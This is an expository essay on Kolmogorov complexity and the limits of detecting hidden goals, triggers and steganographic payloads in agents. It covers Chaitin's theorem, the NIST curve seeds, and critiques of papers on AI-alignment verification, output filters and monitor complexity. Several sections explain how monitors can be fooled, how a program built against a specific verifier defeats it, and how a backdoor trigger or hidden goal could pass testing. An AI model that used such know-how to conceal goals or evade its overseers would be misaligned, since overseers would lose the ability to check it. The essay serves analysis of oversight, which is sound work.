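# Algorithmic information theory and hidden information in agents

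## Kolmogorov complexity and the three questions about hidden information

Algorithmic information theory is the branch of mathematics that measures the information in a single object, such as a text, a picture or a table of numbers, by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin reached the idea independently in the 1960s. Solomonoff wanted a way to assign probabilities to the outcomes of an experiment whose workings are unknown, and Kolmogorov wanted a theory of information that did not rely on probability. The measure is now called Kolmogorov complexity, and mathematicians use it mostly within mathematics, for instance to show that certain computations must be slow or that certain true statements have no proof.

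Kolmogorov complexity also looks well suited to questions about concealment, since at first sight a hidden pattern in a string would make a shorter program possible.

One such question is whether an agent hides a goal. An agent is anything that observes and acts, and its policy is the rule that maps its observations to actions. Suppose a program that approves invoices handles 10,000 test invoices correctly, but contains an extra line that makes it pay the full amount requested whenever a particular 64-bit number appears in the reference field. That number is a trigger, an input condition under which the program behaves differently from what testers saw. A tester who picks reference numbers at random has about one chance in 1.8 quadrillion of hitting it in 10,000 tries.

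A message can also hide another message. Suppose a prisoner writing home chooses between two synonyms, such as "big" and "large" or "start" and "begin", at forty places in the letter. Those choices can carry forty bits, enough to spell an eight-letter name at five bits per letter, and the letter still reads like any other. The hidden content is called the payload, the letter that carries it is the stegotext, and a letter with no hidden message is a covertext.

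A monitor is a program or person that examines an agent's outputs or internals and judges them. Suppose an auditor acting as a monitor receives a million-bit log that the operators describe as sensor noise. She runs every compression program she owns, and none of them shortens it. It is not obvious what would justify her in concluding that the log contains no pattern.

### The shortest program

Fix a universal machine U, meaning a machine (or a programming language) that can run any program whatever. For a string x of zeros and ones, the Kolmogorov complexity of x is

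K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x },

the length in bits of the shortest program p that makes U output x and stop. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity, because "print 0 a million times" is a short program. So do the first million binary digits of π, although they pass for noise. A million coin tosses almost certainly have no program much shorter than the list of tosses itself.

K(x) depends only on which programs exist, so the definition puts no limit on how long p may run and doesn't require that anyone be able to find it. Shen (2015) stresses in *Around Kolmogorov complexity* that the theory contains a decompression algorithm but no compression algorithm.

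An obvious worry is that K(x) depends on the choice of U. The invariance theorem limits the damage. For every other machine V there is a constant c such that, for all strings x,

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c.

The proof works like a self-extracting archive. Let v be a program that makes U imitate V, written so that U can detect where v ends. If p is the shortest program for x on V, then v followed by p is a program for x on U that is |v| bits longer than p. So c = |v|, which does not depend on x. If V is also universal, the inequality holds in both directions, so the two complexities differ by at most a constant, written O(1). For two ordinary programming languages, the constant is the length of an interpreter for one written in the other. This is perhaps hundreds or thousands of bits, which is small compared with a complexity of a million bits.

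The complexity of a particular string, though, can depend almost entirely on the choice of machine. Take any string x, such as the results of a million coin tosses, and build a machine U′ that outputs x on the one-bit program 0. On any program beginning with 1, U′ drops the 1 and does what U would do with the rest. U′ is as universal as U, and programs for U need only one extra bit to run on it, but the complexity of x on U′ is 1. So "x is simpler than y" has no machine-independent meaning for two fixed strings, which is why theorems in this field hold for all strings at once and only up to an additive constant. If a dishonest invoice program is reported to be 80 bits more complex than the honest one, that difference depends on the programming language as well as on the two programs.

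Kolmogorov complexity has two common definitions. The plain version allows any string as a program, while the prefix version requires that no program be the beginning of another, so that a machine reading bit by bit can detect where the program ends. Many authors, including Shen, write C for the plain version and K for the prefix one. Prefix programs are slightly longer. *Relating and contrasting plain and prefix Kolmogorov complexity* (2013) contains a proof that the excess is C(C(x)), the complexity of the number C(x), up to a still smaller term. For a string of a million bits, C(x) has about twenty binary digits, so the excess is roughly twenty bits at most. K can therefore stand for both versions wherever a logarithmic error doesn't matter. The results in *On Empirical Entropy* (2011), for example, hold for either.

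### Most strings have no short program

One can bound the number of strings with short programs without knowing anything about the machine, simply by counting the programs. There is one program of length 0, there are two of length 1, four of length 2, and so on, so the number of programs shorter than n−c bits is at most

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−c−1) = 2^(n−c) − 1.

Each program outputs at most one string, so fewer than 2^(n−c) strings have a program shorter than n−c bits. There are 2^n strings of n bits, so the fraction with a program that short is below 2^(−c). This bound has no hidden constant and holds for both versions of K.

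With c = 10, fewer than one string in 1,024 has a program that saves more than 10 bits. With c = 20, fewer than one in a million has a program that saves more than 20. These fractions do not depend on the length n. A string is incompressible if its shortest program is about as long as the string itself, and nearly all strings are close to that. Shen asks readers to explain why nobody should buy a program whose vendor claims it can shrink every sufficiently long file to 90 per cent of its size. There are 2^1,000,000 files of a million bits but fewer than 2^900,001 outputs of the advertised length, so different files would have to share the same compressed version.

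The count also applies to any real compressor. If the results of 80,000 coin tosses are stored as a 10,000-byte file, any compression program that existed before the tosses has less than a 2^(−80) chance of shortening the file by more than 10 bytes.

If the auditor's log is noise, she should expect to fail to compress it. But she wants to infer from her failure that the log is noise, and the counting argument supports that inference much less strongly. Ordinary compressors would also fail on the digits of π, which a short program can generate.

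Incompressible strings still contain patterns. A long incompressible string of n bits must contain a run of zeros nearly log₂ n long, because the strings without one form a set so small that a string's position in a list of the set would be a shorter description of it. For example, fewer than one in a million random logs of a million bits lack a run of fifteen zeros. A monitor who searches random logs for suspicious streaks will therefore find many.

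### What two strings share

Suppose a program may read a second string y while it runs. The fewest bits such a program needs in order to print x is called the conditional complexity, K(x|y). Shen gives the example of sending a file to a friend who already has a similar one, where it is enough to send the changes. If y is the honest invoice program and x the dishonest one, K(x|y) is roughly the number of bits needed to describe the extra line, which is about 64 for the trigger if its author chose it at random, plus a little more for the instruction to pay. The inequality K(x|y) ≤ K(x) + O(1) always holds, because a program can ignore y.

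Write K(x,y) for the complexity of the two strings coded together as one. The algorithmic mutual information is

I(x:y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y),

the saving from describing x and y together instead of separately. Take an incompressible string of 3,000 bits, and let x be its first 2,000 bits and y its last 2,000. Each has complexity of about 2,000, the pair has complexity of about 3,000, and I(x:y) is about 1,000, the length of the overlap.

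The central theorem on the subject is the symmetry of information, which Kolmogorov and Leonid Levin proved:

K(x,y) = K(y) + K(x|y), up to an error of order log K(x,y).

One direction is easy. A program for y, followed by a program that computes x from y, describes the pair, and the logarithmic term covers the bits needed to mark where one ends and the other begins. Shen's account of the other direction uses counting. Let a = K(x,y), and consider all pairs of complexity at most a. There are at most about 2^a of them. Suppose that about 2^b of these pairs have y as their second member. Given y, one can identify x by its position in the list of those pairs, which takes b bits, so K(x|y) is at most about b. Only about 2^(a−b) strings can be the second member of that many pairs, because there are at most about 2^a pairs in total. One can therefore identify y by its position among those strings,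 so K(y) is at most about a−b. Adding the two bounds shows that K(y) + K(x|y) is at most about a. The error is logarithmic because writing down a and b themselves takes a logarithmic number of bits.

Swap the roles of x and y, compare, and it follows that

K(x) − K(x|y) = K(y) − K(y|x) = I(x:y), up to the same error.

Knowing y shortens the description of x by as much as knowing x shortens the description of y.

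A careful version of the proof gives an error of up to three times log₂ K(x,y), plus smaller terms. For a letter with a complexity of 10,000 bits, that is about 40 bits, as large as the prisoner's entire payload. The theorem is therefore informative about large amounts of shared information but of little use for small ones. Levin's sharper form for prefix complexity reduces the error to a constant, but it requires supplying K(y) along with y.

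The other caution, given in *Two heads are better than two tapes*, is that the word "helpful" can mislead here, because the theorem does not address how hard it is to compute either string from the other. For example, two large primes determine their product and the product determines the primes, so in terms of K each is as helpful as it could be. Multiplying the primes is fast, but nobody has published a fast method for factoring the product on an ordinary computer. Time-bounded complexity, which counts only programs that finish within a set number of steps, can capture this difference.

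### Why nobody can compute K, and how anyone can bound it

No program can compute K(x) for every x. If one could, a short program could use it to search through all strings and output the first one with K(x) > m. This program would need only about log₂ m bits to write down m, plus a constant, so for large m its length would be far less than m. That contradicts K(x) > m, which means that no program of m bits or fewer outputs x.

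For example, suppose the search procedure takes 5,000 bits and m = 6,000. Writing 6,000 in binary takes 13 bits, so a program of about 5,013 bits would output a string that has no program of 6,000 bits or fewer. Shen presents the argument as a formal version of Berry's paradox about "the smallest natural number which cannot be defined by twelve English words", a phrase that has twelve words and seems to define the number. His version is also stronger than the claim that K is uncomputable. It shows that any computable procedure that produces only correct lower bounds on K never produces a bound above some fixed number. Chaitin applied the same argument to mathematical proof, which creates a problem for the auditor who hopes to certify her log.

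K(x) can be approximated from above. The procedure is to run all programs up to slightly more than the length of x in parallel, one step of each at a time, and to record the length of the shortest program so far that has output x and stopped. This record never rises, and it eventually reaches K(x). In general, there is no way to know when it has done so, because a shorter program that is still running may yet output x or may run forever.

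Finding a 300,000-bit program that outputs her million-bit log proves to the auditor that the log has a great deal of structure, and no later discovery can undo that. If she finds no such program, she has learned only that none of the programs she has tried so far works.

### A source and a string

There is an older theory of information, Claude Shannon's from 1948, and many arguments about hidden messages use it instead. Its basic quantity is entropy. For a source that emits message x with probability p(x),

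H = Σ p(x) log₂ (1/p(x)),

which is, to within one bit, the average number of bits per message under the best possible code. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, bring out the contrast with a source that has only two messages. Its entropy is at most one bit, whatever the messages are. Yet both messages can have as high a Kolmogorov complexity as one likes. If a friend has agreed to send one of two long novels, the arrival of the novel resolves one bit of uncertainty, and the novel still has no short program. Kolmogorov thought the probabilistic definition convincing for "a stream of congratulatory telegrams" and could not see how to apply it to a novel.

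Entropy is a property of a source, while K is a property of a single string. For a source whose probabilities a program can compute, the average K of its messages equals the entropy, up to a constant that depends on the source. *Revisiting entropy and entropy-related magnitudes of a symbolic sequence and their estimation* (2026) describes the same correspondence. Entropy and K can differ for a single outcome, and *An operational characterization of mutual information in algorithmic information theory* (Romashchenko and Zimand, 2019) gives a good example.

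In a one-time pad, two parties share a key k of n random bits. The sender flips each bit of the message m where k has a 1 and sends the result c. This is perfectly secure in Shannon's theory, because every c is equally likely whatever m is. Suppose, though, that the bits of k all happen to be zero. No bit flips, and the sender transmits the message unencrypted. The source of the key still has n bits of entropy, and the security theorem is still true. Romashchenko and Zimand point out that Shannon's theory offers no way to describe what is wrong with this particular key. In Kolmogorov's theory, the problem is that the key has a complexity of about log₂ n when it should have about n.

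The counting bound shows how rare such accidents are. It still holds when every program gets m as an extra input, so for any fixed message, fewer than one key in a thousand has K(k|m) below n−10. For any other key, K(c|m) is at least n−10, up to a constant, because m and c together determine k. Since c is n bits long, K(c) is at most n plus a constant (a logarithmic term in the prefix version). Knowing the message therefore shortens the description of c by about ten bits at most. The all-zero key is an exception because it makes c equal to m, so the two share all their information.

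Inspecting the keys and discarding bad ones, such as the all-zero key, strictly speaking breaks perfect security, because an eavesdropper who sees the ciphertext c then learns that the message was not c. The leak is negligible for a long key, but it shows that the two theories answer different questions. A guard who reads hundreds of letters to check whether prisoners choose between "big" and "large" the way other people do is asking about a source. The auditor has a single log, with no agreed probability distribution behind it, and is asking about a string.

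### Three grades of result

When people apply algorithmic information theory to agents and messages, they get results that differ considerably in how well established they are, and it is easy to cite one kind as though it were another.

Some results apply directly to the question being asked. No program computes K(x) for every x, so no software monitor could measure exactly how much regularity every record contains. The counting bound likewise applies directly to the question of what share of all possible logs a compressor could shorten.

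Others are theorems about an idealised model. The symmetry of information, for example, applies to two complete strings and programs with unlimited time. A real monitor has limited time and usually sees only part of what the agent did. The theorem may still be a good guide to such a monitor, but that requires a separate argument, which can be disputed even if the proof is sound. Results on perfect security for a hidden message are also of this kind if they assume that the sender knows the exact probability distribution of innocent messages.

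The remaining arguments are analogies. One example is the claim that a deceptive agent must be more complex than an honest one because it has to keep two stories straight. This may be true, but theorems about K(x) don't support it unless its proponents specify which strings they are comparing and on which machine. Someone could turn the analogy into a theorem about a model by writing families of honest and deceptive policies as programs in one language and proving that the gap in length outgrows any constant. People could then debate whether real agents resemble the model.

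## Proving that a record hides nothing

After failing with compressors, the auditor might look for a mathematical proof that no program much shorter than her million-bit log outputs it. If the log is noise, the counting bound makes this statement almost certainly true. But no such proof exists for any log in the standard systems of mathematics.

### Chaitin's theorem

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference exact enough for a program to check whether a given text is a valid proof. The usual example is ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, in which mathematicians could in principle write out nearly all of their work. A system is sound if every statement it proves is true. Chaitin (1974) studied how many bits of axioms it takes to prove a given set of theorems, and the best-known result of that work is the following:

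For every sound formal system T, there is a number L such that T cannot prove "K(x) > L" for any string x.

Consider a program that goes through all texts in order of length and checks whether each is a valid proof in T. As soon as it finds a proof of "K(x) > L" for some x, it outputs that x and stops. The program consists of a fixed part, q bits long, and the number L, which takes about 2 log₂ L bits if the machine has to detect where the number ends. For a large enough L, the total, q + 2 log₂ L, is at most L. Suppose that, for such an L, T proves "K(x) > L" for at least one string x. The program then outputs one such x, so that x has a program of at most L bits. But T is sound, so x has no program that short. This contradiction shows that T cannot prove "K(x) > L" for any x when L is large enough.

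This is the argument that K is uncomputable, with a search through proofs instead of strings. The search might take longer than the age of the universe, but K does not depend on running time.

The theorem needs a weaker assumption than soundness. Marandjian (2001), in *RE*, quotes a version by Harvey Friedman that requires only that T be consistent and include a modest amount of arithmetic. These assumptions are enough because, if the search stopped and output x, a step-by-step record of it would amount to a proof in T that K(x) ≤ L, and T would be inconsistent.

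### How large L is

L is slightly larger than q, the length of a program that lists the proofs of T. Programmers have written checkers for set-theory proofs in a few hundred lines of code, which might compress to something like 25,000 bits. Writing L takes about 30 more bits, so L is about 25,030 bits, or three kilobytes. The auditor's million-bit log is about forty times as long. All but a fraction 2^(−974,969) of logs that long have a complexity above 25,030 bits, but ZFC doesn't prove this for any of them.

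That figure is a rough estimate for an ordinary programming language. If a language had a built-in command for listing the proofs of ZFC, L would fall to a few dozen bits. Exact constants exist for a related quantity, Ω, the probability that a universal machine halts when it reads its program from coin tosses. Chaitin wrote out one such machine in a dialect of Lisp and proved that a theory T can settle at most K(T) + 15,328 bits of that machine's Ω. In *A version of Ω for which ZFC can not predict a single bit*, Solovay (1999) constructed a universal machine for which ZFC can't settle any bits of Ω.

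Raatikainen argues in *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem* that L does not measure how powerful a formal system is, although popular accounts often treat it that way. Padding the axioms shows part of the problem. Suppose we add to ZFC the axiom "s = s", where s is a record of a million coin tosses. The axioms are now about a million bits more complex, but they prove exactly the same theorems, so a monitor that uses them can prove no higher bounds on K than it could with ZFC alone.

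The auditor could add the axiom "this log has a complexity above 900,000". If that is true, the enlarged system is still sound and proves what she wants in one line, but she has assumed her conclusion. She would have much better grounds if she had watched someone produce the log by tossing a coin a million times. She could then believe that its complexity is at least 999,980, with less than a one-in-a-million chance of error. That evidence is about how the log was made, and examining the log itself cannot replace it.

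### A test that only rejects

Every true upper bound on K(x) has a proof, because the record of running a short enough program that outputs x proves it, but no lower bound above L has a proof.

This makes compressibility a one-sided statistical test. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) define the randomness discrepancy of an n-bit string x as n − K(x), and note that it can be used to reject the hypothesis that x was drawn uniformly at random. By the counting bound, a program 40 bits shorter than x is very strong evidence against that hypothesis, if the tester fixed the machine before seeing x. Failing to find such a program doesn't confirm the hypothesis.

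The theorem limits proofs about all patterns at once, so the auditor can still rule out particular ones. She can prove that her log contains no run of forty zeros by reading it. Given enough time, she can also prove that no program of up to 30 bits outputs the log within a million steps, by running all two billion or so of them for that long. But for any length above the threshold, she can't prove that no program up to that length ever outputs the log.

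Even a proof that the log is incompressible would not show that it hides nothing. A message encrypted with a one-time pad is incompressible for nearly every key, so the entire log could be an encrypted message.

### The elliptic-curve seeds

For 26 years, cryptographers had a real version of the auditor's problem. Many websites prove their identity with digital signatures based on elliptic curves, which are equations of the form

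y² = x³ − 3x + b (mod p),

where p is a large prime. Multiplying a point on the curve by a secret number is easy, and recovering the number from the result is infeasible as far as anyone knows. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, explains the worry about b. Nearly every value seems to give a secure curve, but someone might know of rare values that make the secret easy to recover, and choose one on purpose.

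The US standards agency NIST published its curves in 2000 with a partial safeguard. Each b came from a 160-bit number called a seed, which went through SHA-1, a hash function that scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody was expected to be able to steer the output. A dishonest designer therefore couldn't work back from a weak b to a seed. But the designer could try many seeds and keep one that gave a weak curve, so the hash reassures only people who know where the seed came from. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the AI company's account of how it traced the seeds, the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explaining them. The NSA had also, as Cook notes, put a backdoor into a different standard, a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG.

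Jerry Solinas, the NSA mathematician responsible, recalled in emails that he had hashed a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", but had forgotten the wording. People tried many variations without success, which ruled out only those phrases. Chaitin's theorem doesn't apply to strings as short as 160 bits, which are far below L, but in practice nobody could prove that the seeds had no short origin either.

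Anthropic announced in October 2026 that the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves came from a standard random number generator started from the clock. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, rewrote the procedure and got the same seeds. The program uses the time in seconds since 1970 to set the starting state of drand48, a generator in the standard C library. It then draws 20 bytes at a time as a candidate seed until the resulting curve meets the requirements. For P-256, the most widely used of the curves, the clock read 871,696,354, which was 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, and the published seed was the 1,842nd candidate.

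The clock reading and the candidate number take 30 and 11 bits to write, against 160 for the seed. For one seed, the procedure's code might take up all the bits saved. But the same procedure yields ten published seeds, five for NIST's curves and five for those of an earlier banking standard, from only six clock readings. The readings take 180 bits and ten candidate numbers of 13 bits each take 130, so 310 bits of data replace 1,600. Even with a generous 1,000 bits for a C program that calls drand48 and picks out the right candidates, the description is 290 bits shorter than the seeds. The probability that ten random seeds would be that compressible is below 2^(−290).

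The seeds match the output of drand48 at particular seconds in 1997 and 1998, which would be very unlikely if someone had searched all 2^160 possible seeds for weak curves. So a dishonest chooser must have searched only among seeds with such an origin. Valsorda's generous count starts with the roughly 63 million seconds in two years, which give 26 bits of choice. Allowing any of the first sixteen usable candidates at each second adds 4 bits, for a total of about 30 bits, or a billion choices.

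If SHA-1 makes these billion choices behave like random draws, and one curve in a trillion is weak, the chance that any of them gives a weak curve is about one in a thousand. To be fairly sure of success, the NSA would have had to know of a weakness affecting at least one curve in a billion or so. Valsorda cites an argument by Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes that public research would be very unlikely to have missed a weakness known to the NSA for so many years. He also describes a scenario by Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange in which the chooser uses 70 bits of freedom to reach a hypothetical class of weak curves, but a billion choices give only about 30 bits, which is far too few.

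Some doubt remains because the 30 bits were counted with the procedure fixed. Someone who had tried a thousand procedures would have had 10 more bits of choice. Kolmogorov complexity does not help here, because a 1,000-bit program has far more possible variants than a 160-bit seed has values. The argument works because drand48 was an ordinary library routine with few equally ordinary alternatives, which is a good judgement about 1990s software but does not follow from a theorem.

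The record also has an unexplained gap. The six runs produced 21 usable candidates, but only ten became published seeds. In the P-256 run, the 876th candidate would have worked too. Valsorda suspects that a bug, or an extra use of the generator during testing, caused the skips, but no explanation he tried fits well. *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means* (Owen, 2026) lists other things that remain unexplained, including most of the base points, the fixed starting points that the standard specifies for each curve.

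Cook's statement that the curves "were not seeded with a backdoor" goes a little further than the evidence. It is now very hard to believe that anyone deliberately chose weak seeds, but the origin of the seeds can't rule out a weakness that affects a large share of all curves.

The hidden pattern in the NIST seeds cleared the suspect, because it showed that the seeds came from a routine process that left little room for manipulation. There had seemed to be far more room for it when the seeds looked random. A monitor who treats every pattern as a sign of guilt and every incompressible string as a sign of innocence would have misjudged the seeds both before and after the pattern was found.

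### Does complexity prevent anyone from certifying compliance?

In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) uses Chaitin's theorem to argue that no fixed verifier can certify all safe behaviour. Most of the steps in the argument are correct.

Hasan encodes a single interaction as a string x that contains the input z, the output y and a policy Π. P(x) is the statement that y satisfies Π on input z. For a self-driving car, z might be the sensor readings, y a decision to brake, and Π a minimum stopping distance. A verifier is a sound formal system T, and it certifies x if T proves P(x).

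His one substantive assumption is that, for infinitely many lengths m, at least 2^(m−d) of the 2^m strings comply, where d is a constant. With d = 10, that is at least one string in 1,024. The assumption is reasonable for many policies. He then correctly concludes from the counting bound that some compliant string of each such length has a complexity of at least m − d, so compliant interactions can be arbitrarily complex.

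Theorem 1 then states that, for large n, T proves no statement of the form "P(x) and K(x) > n". This is true, but the choice of P is irrelevant. A proof of such a statement would also prove K(x) > n, which Chaitin's theorem already rules out. The same proof would work if P(x) were replaced with "2 + 2 = 4".

The mistake is in the corollary that no such T can certify all compliant interactions above a given complexity. To certify x, T only has to prove P(x), not that x is complex. T can't prove both together, but that doesn't prevent it from proving P(x) alone.

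The corollary is false for a simple policy even though every premise holds. Let Π require that the output be at most 1,000 characters long. Checking whether x complies only requires counting characters, a short finite calculation that any T with basic arithmetic can reproduce as a proof. T therefore certifies every compliant x, whatever its complexity. The plentifulness assumption also holds. If Π and an empty output take up a fixed number of bits, d, at the front of x, the input can fill the remaining m − d bits in any way, which gives 2^(m−d) compliant strings of length m.

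The same goes for the stopping distance. A million bits of sensor data may have no shorter description, but if the policy requires the car to stop at least two metres before the nearest object in z, a program can find that object and do the subtraction. More generally, if some program can confirm P(x) whenever it is true, T can certify every compliant x.

As a remedy, Hasan suggests that each output carry its own proof π that it complies, so that the verifier only has to check π. But π must be a proof in some system that the checker accepts, and his definition of certification already amounts to the existence of a valid π. So if the corollary were true, there would be compliant interactions for which nobody could ever supply π. Attached proofs are still a good idea, because finding a proof can take impossibly long and checking one is usually quick.

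If no program can list the strings that comply with a policy, a sound T must fail to prove compliance for infinitely many of them. This is because a program can list everything T proves, and if T missed only finitely many compliant strings, adding those by hand would complete the list. One such policy is "the output must have no program shorter than half its length", where Chaitin's theorem applies directly to P(x). Another is a policy about what a program will do on every possible input. In these cases the limit comes from the policy, not from the complexity of x.

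### Rice's theorem and the single program

Whether an invoice program ever overpays depends on its behaviour on every possible input, and Rice's theorem (1953) covers such questions. A property of programs is semantic if it depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial semantic property.

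The proof uses Alan Turing's result that no algorithm decides, for every program M and input i, whether M halts on i. Suppose an algorithm D decided some semantic property. Assume that a program that never halts on any input lacks the property (if it has the property, the same argument works for the opposite property), and let g be a program that has it. For any M and i, we can write a program N that first runs M on i, ignores the result, and then behaves like g. If M halts on i, N has the property; otherwise N never halts and lacks it. Running D on N would therefore decide whether M halts on i, which no algorithm can do for every M and i.

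Rice's theorem only rules out a method that works for every program. For any one invoice program there is a definite answer, and the theorem doesn't prevent anyone from finding it. If the program is twenty lines long, a careful reader will see the line that tests for the 64-bit trigger. The theorem also allows a monitor that answers "don't know" on enough programs. It doesn't cover properties of the code itself. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the example of having at most 100 states, which a program can check by counting.

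*The Unverifiability* replies to a more optimistic paper, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, by Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024). They accept that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned, meaning that a given judge function approves its output on every input. But they point out that developers don't have to work with arbitrary systems. Developers can start with components that provably have a property, combine them only by operations that preserve it, and so build infinitely many systems that are guaranteed to have it.

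They also consider systems that always halt and take inputs of a fixed length of N bits. The question is decidable for these systems because a checker can in principle run them on all 2^N inputs, though this is rarely practical. If the reference field were the only input of the invoice program, there would be 2^64 cases, and a machine testing a billion a second would need almost 600 years. A whole invoice of 1,000 bits would have 2^1000 cases, far too many to test.

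Melo and colleagues' less demanding proposal is a filter. The judge function examines each output before release, and if it disapproves, the system emits a harmless stock answer instead. For invoices, the judge could compare each payment with the amount owed and block any excess. The trigger would then have no effect on payments, even though nobody had found it. The guarantee covers only the outputs, so the program could still contain a concealed goal, which might show itself in ways the judge doesn't examine. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that writing the judge function is the main difficulty, and that the guarantee can fail when a system runs in an open-ended loop, because it may never reach an output to judge. They would therefore limit the number of steps.

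Gumbau Mezquita objects that such checks cover one fixed finite system at a time, whereas a system that rewrites itself could turn into any of infinitely many others. Trakhtenbrot's theorem of 1950 rules out a general method for checking them all, because it shows that no program can list exactly the statements that hold in all finite structures. The complete record of a halting computation is one example of a finite structure. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety.

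The theorem is correct, but the conclusion is too strong. Suppose a system can rewrite any part of itself except its output filter and step limit, which are protected by hardware. Its behaviour can keep changing indefinitely, and every version will still emit only outputs that the judge approves. Rice's and Trakhtenbrot's theorems rule out a method that works for every way a system could modify itself, but a designer who can restrict the modifications needs a proof only for the ones allowed. Whether a highly capable system would still be useful under such restrictions, and whether the restrictions would hold, are serious questions that computability theory doesn't settle.

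One can also construct a program that defeats a specific monitor. In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan consider a system A that classifies programs as "well-behaved" (they always halt), "not well-behaved" or "don't know". They write a program that runs A on its own code, loops forever if A answers "well-behaved", and otherwise halts. If A is never wrong, it can't answer "well-behaved" for this program. The program therefore halts, and anyone who assumes that A is accurate can prove this, even though A can't classify the program correctly.

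They conclude that no system can be accurate, trusted and at least as good as humans at reasoning, but they stress that this holds for their strict definitions and might not hold for looser ones. The caution is necessary because an earlier version, *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), used "safe" for a system that never makes a false claim, which has little to do with what most people mean by a safe AI system. In the simplest case, where A always gives an answer, a person can run the program and see that it stops, without needing the proof.

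Melo and colleagues use the same method against their imagined verifier. Their model runs the verifier on its own code and then does the opposite of what the verifier predicted. Both constructions require the agent to contain a working copy of its monitor, so neither is an example of a small agent that a much larger monitor cannot judge.

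## Must a monitor be as complex as the agent it watches?

A monitor is usually much smaller than the agent it watches. Some writers on AI safety argue that oversight will therefore fail, because an effective check must be as complex as the system it checks. They cite Ashby's law of requisite variety and the Conant–Ashby good regulator theorem, two results from cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), though neither is about program length. A theorem about program length does resemble their claim, but it applies to monitors that predict an agent's behaviour, and many monitors only have to judge behaviour they can already see.

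### Ashby's law of requisite variety

Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, derived the law from a game between a disturber D and a regulator R. D picks a row of a table, R sees the choice and picks a column, and the entry where they meet is the outcome. R wants as few different outcomes as possible. Suppose no outcome appears twice in the same column. In a table with c columns, each outcome then appears at most c times, so it can cover at most c of the r rows, and R can't get below r/c different outcomes. With nine rows and three columns, at least three outcomes remain. If V stands for the logarithm of the number of options, the law is

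V_O ≥ V_D − V_R,

where O is the outcome.

Variety measures how many moves R has available, not the length of the rule that chooses among them. In one of Ashby's exercises, D and R are whole numbers, the outcome is R − 2D, and the target is 37. R needs a different move for every value of D, so if D can be any million-bit number, R needs about a million bits of variety, even though the rule for choosing the move is short: R = 2D + 37.

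The law also depends on the condition about repeated outcomes, which Ashby relaxes a few pages later. If an outcome can appear up to k times in a column, the bound weakens to V_O ≥ V_D − log k − V_R. Take Melo and colleagues' filter, which replaces rejected outputs with a stock answer, and suppose the agent can produce 2^1000 different outputs, so V_D is 1,000 bits. The filter has two moves, "pass" and "block", so V_R is one bit. Every entry in the "block" column is the same stock answer, so log k is 1,000, and the lower bound on V_O is 1,000 − 1,000 − 1 = −1, which is no restriction. Ashby similarly contrasts a fencer, who must parry each thrust differently, with a tortoise, whose shell stops all kinds of blows in the same way.

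Heylighen and Joslyn, in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, point out that the popular version of the law, in which a controller always needs at least as much variety as the disturbances, "does not hold in general". A bacterium, for example, copes with a complicated environment using two actions, increasing or decreasing its random movement. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam (2025), in *A Formal Definition of Scale-Dependent Complexity*, state the law with the necessary qualification that a system must match the complexity only of those behaviours of its environment "that require distinct responses".

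A monitor sometimes needs several distinct responses. Blocking a payment is safe whatever the invoice, but no single autopilot action is safe in every gust of wind. A monitor that overrides the autopilot therefore needs a backup controller with enough different actions to keep the plane level, though this controller can be much simpler than the autopilot. Similarly, suppose a human supervisor can send an agent one of sixteen instructions an hour. If the agent's problem in a given hour could be any of a hundred that each need a different instruction, she can't deal with all of them. A longer program for choosing the instructions wouldn't help, because the limit is on how much she can communicate.

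### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, consider a system whose states s occur with fixed probabilities. A regulator responds to each s with an action r, possibly chosen at random, and s and r together determine an outcome z. A regulator is optimal if it minimizes the entropy of the outcomes, H(Z). They prove that the simplest optimal regulator always responds to the same state with the same action, so its behavior is a mapping from S to R.

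To prove this, suppose an optimal regulator sometimes picks r₁ and sometimes r₂ in the same state, with different outcomes. Moving a little probability from the less likely outcome to the more likely one makes the distribution more uneven and lowers its entropy, so the regulator wasn't optimal. All the actions it uses in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, so we can keep any one of them and drop the rest.

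So the "model" in the title is only a rule without randomness. If the same action is best in every state, a regulator that always takes it satisfies the theorem, even though it ignores the state. As *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* explains, Conant and Ashby use "simplest" to mean free of unnecessary randomness, which is different from having the shortest program. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* quotes John Wentworth, who calls the title's claim "simply false" if making a model means reconstructing a system's variables and structure. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, note that research on artificial life has produced many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model.

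The criterion of success is also a poor fit for oversight. An invoice program that loses exactly the same sum every day has an outcome entropy of zero, which is optimal under this criterion.

### Predicting behaviour

Suppose a monitor is a program of m bits that takes the agent's input z and outputs exactly the behaviour x that the agent will produce. Then

K(x|z) ≤ m + O(1).

The monitor is itself a program that outputs the agent's behaviour x given the input z, so the shortest such program can't be longer than the monitor, up to an additive constant. A 10,000-bit monitor therefore can't predict a million bits of behaviour that are incompressible given the input.

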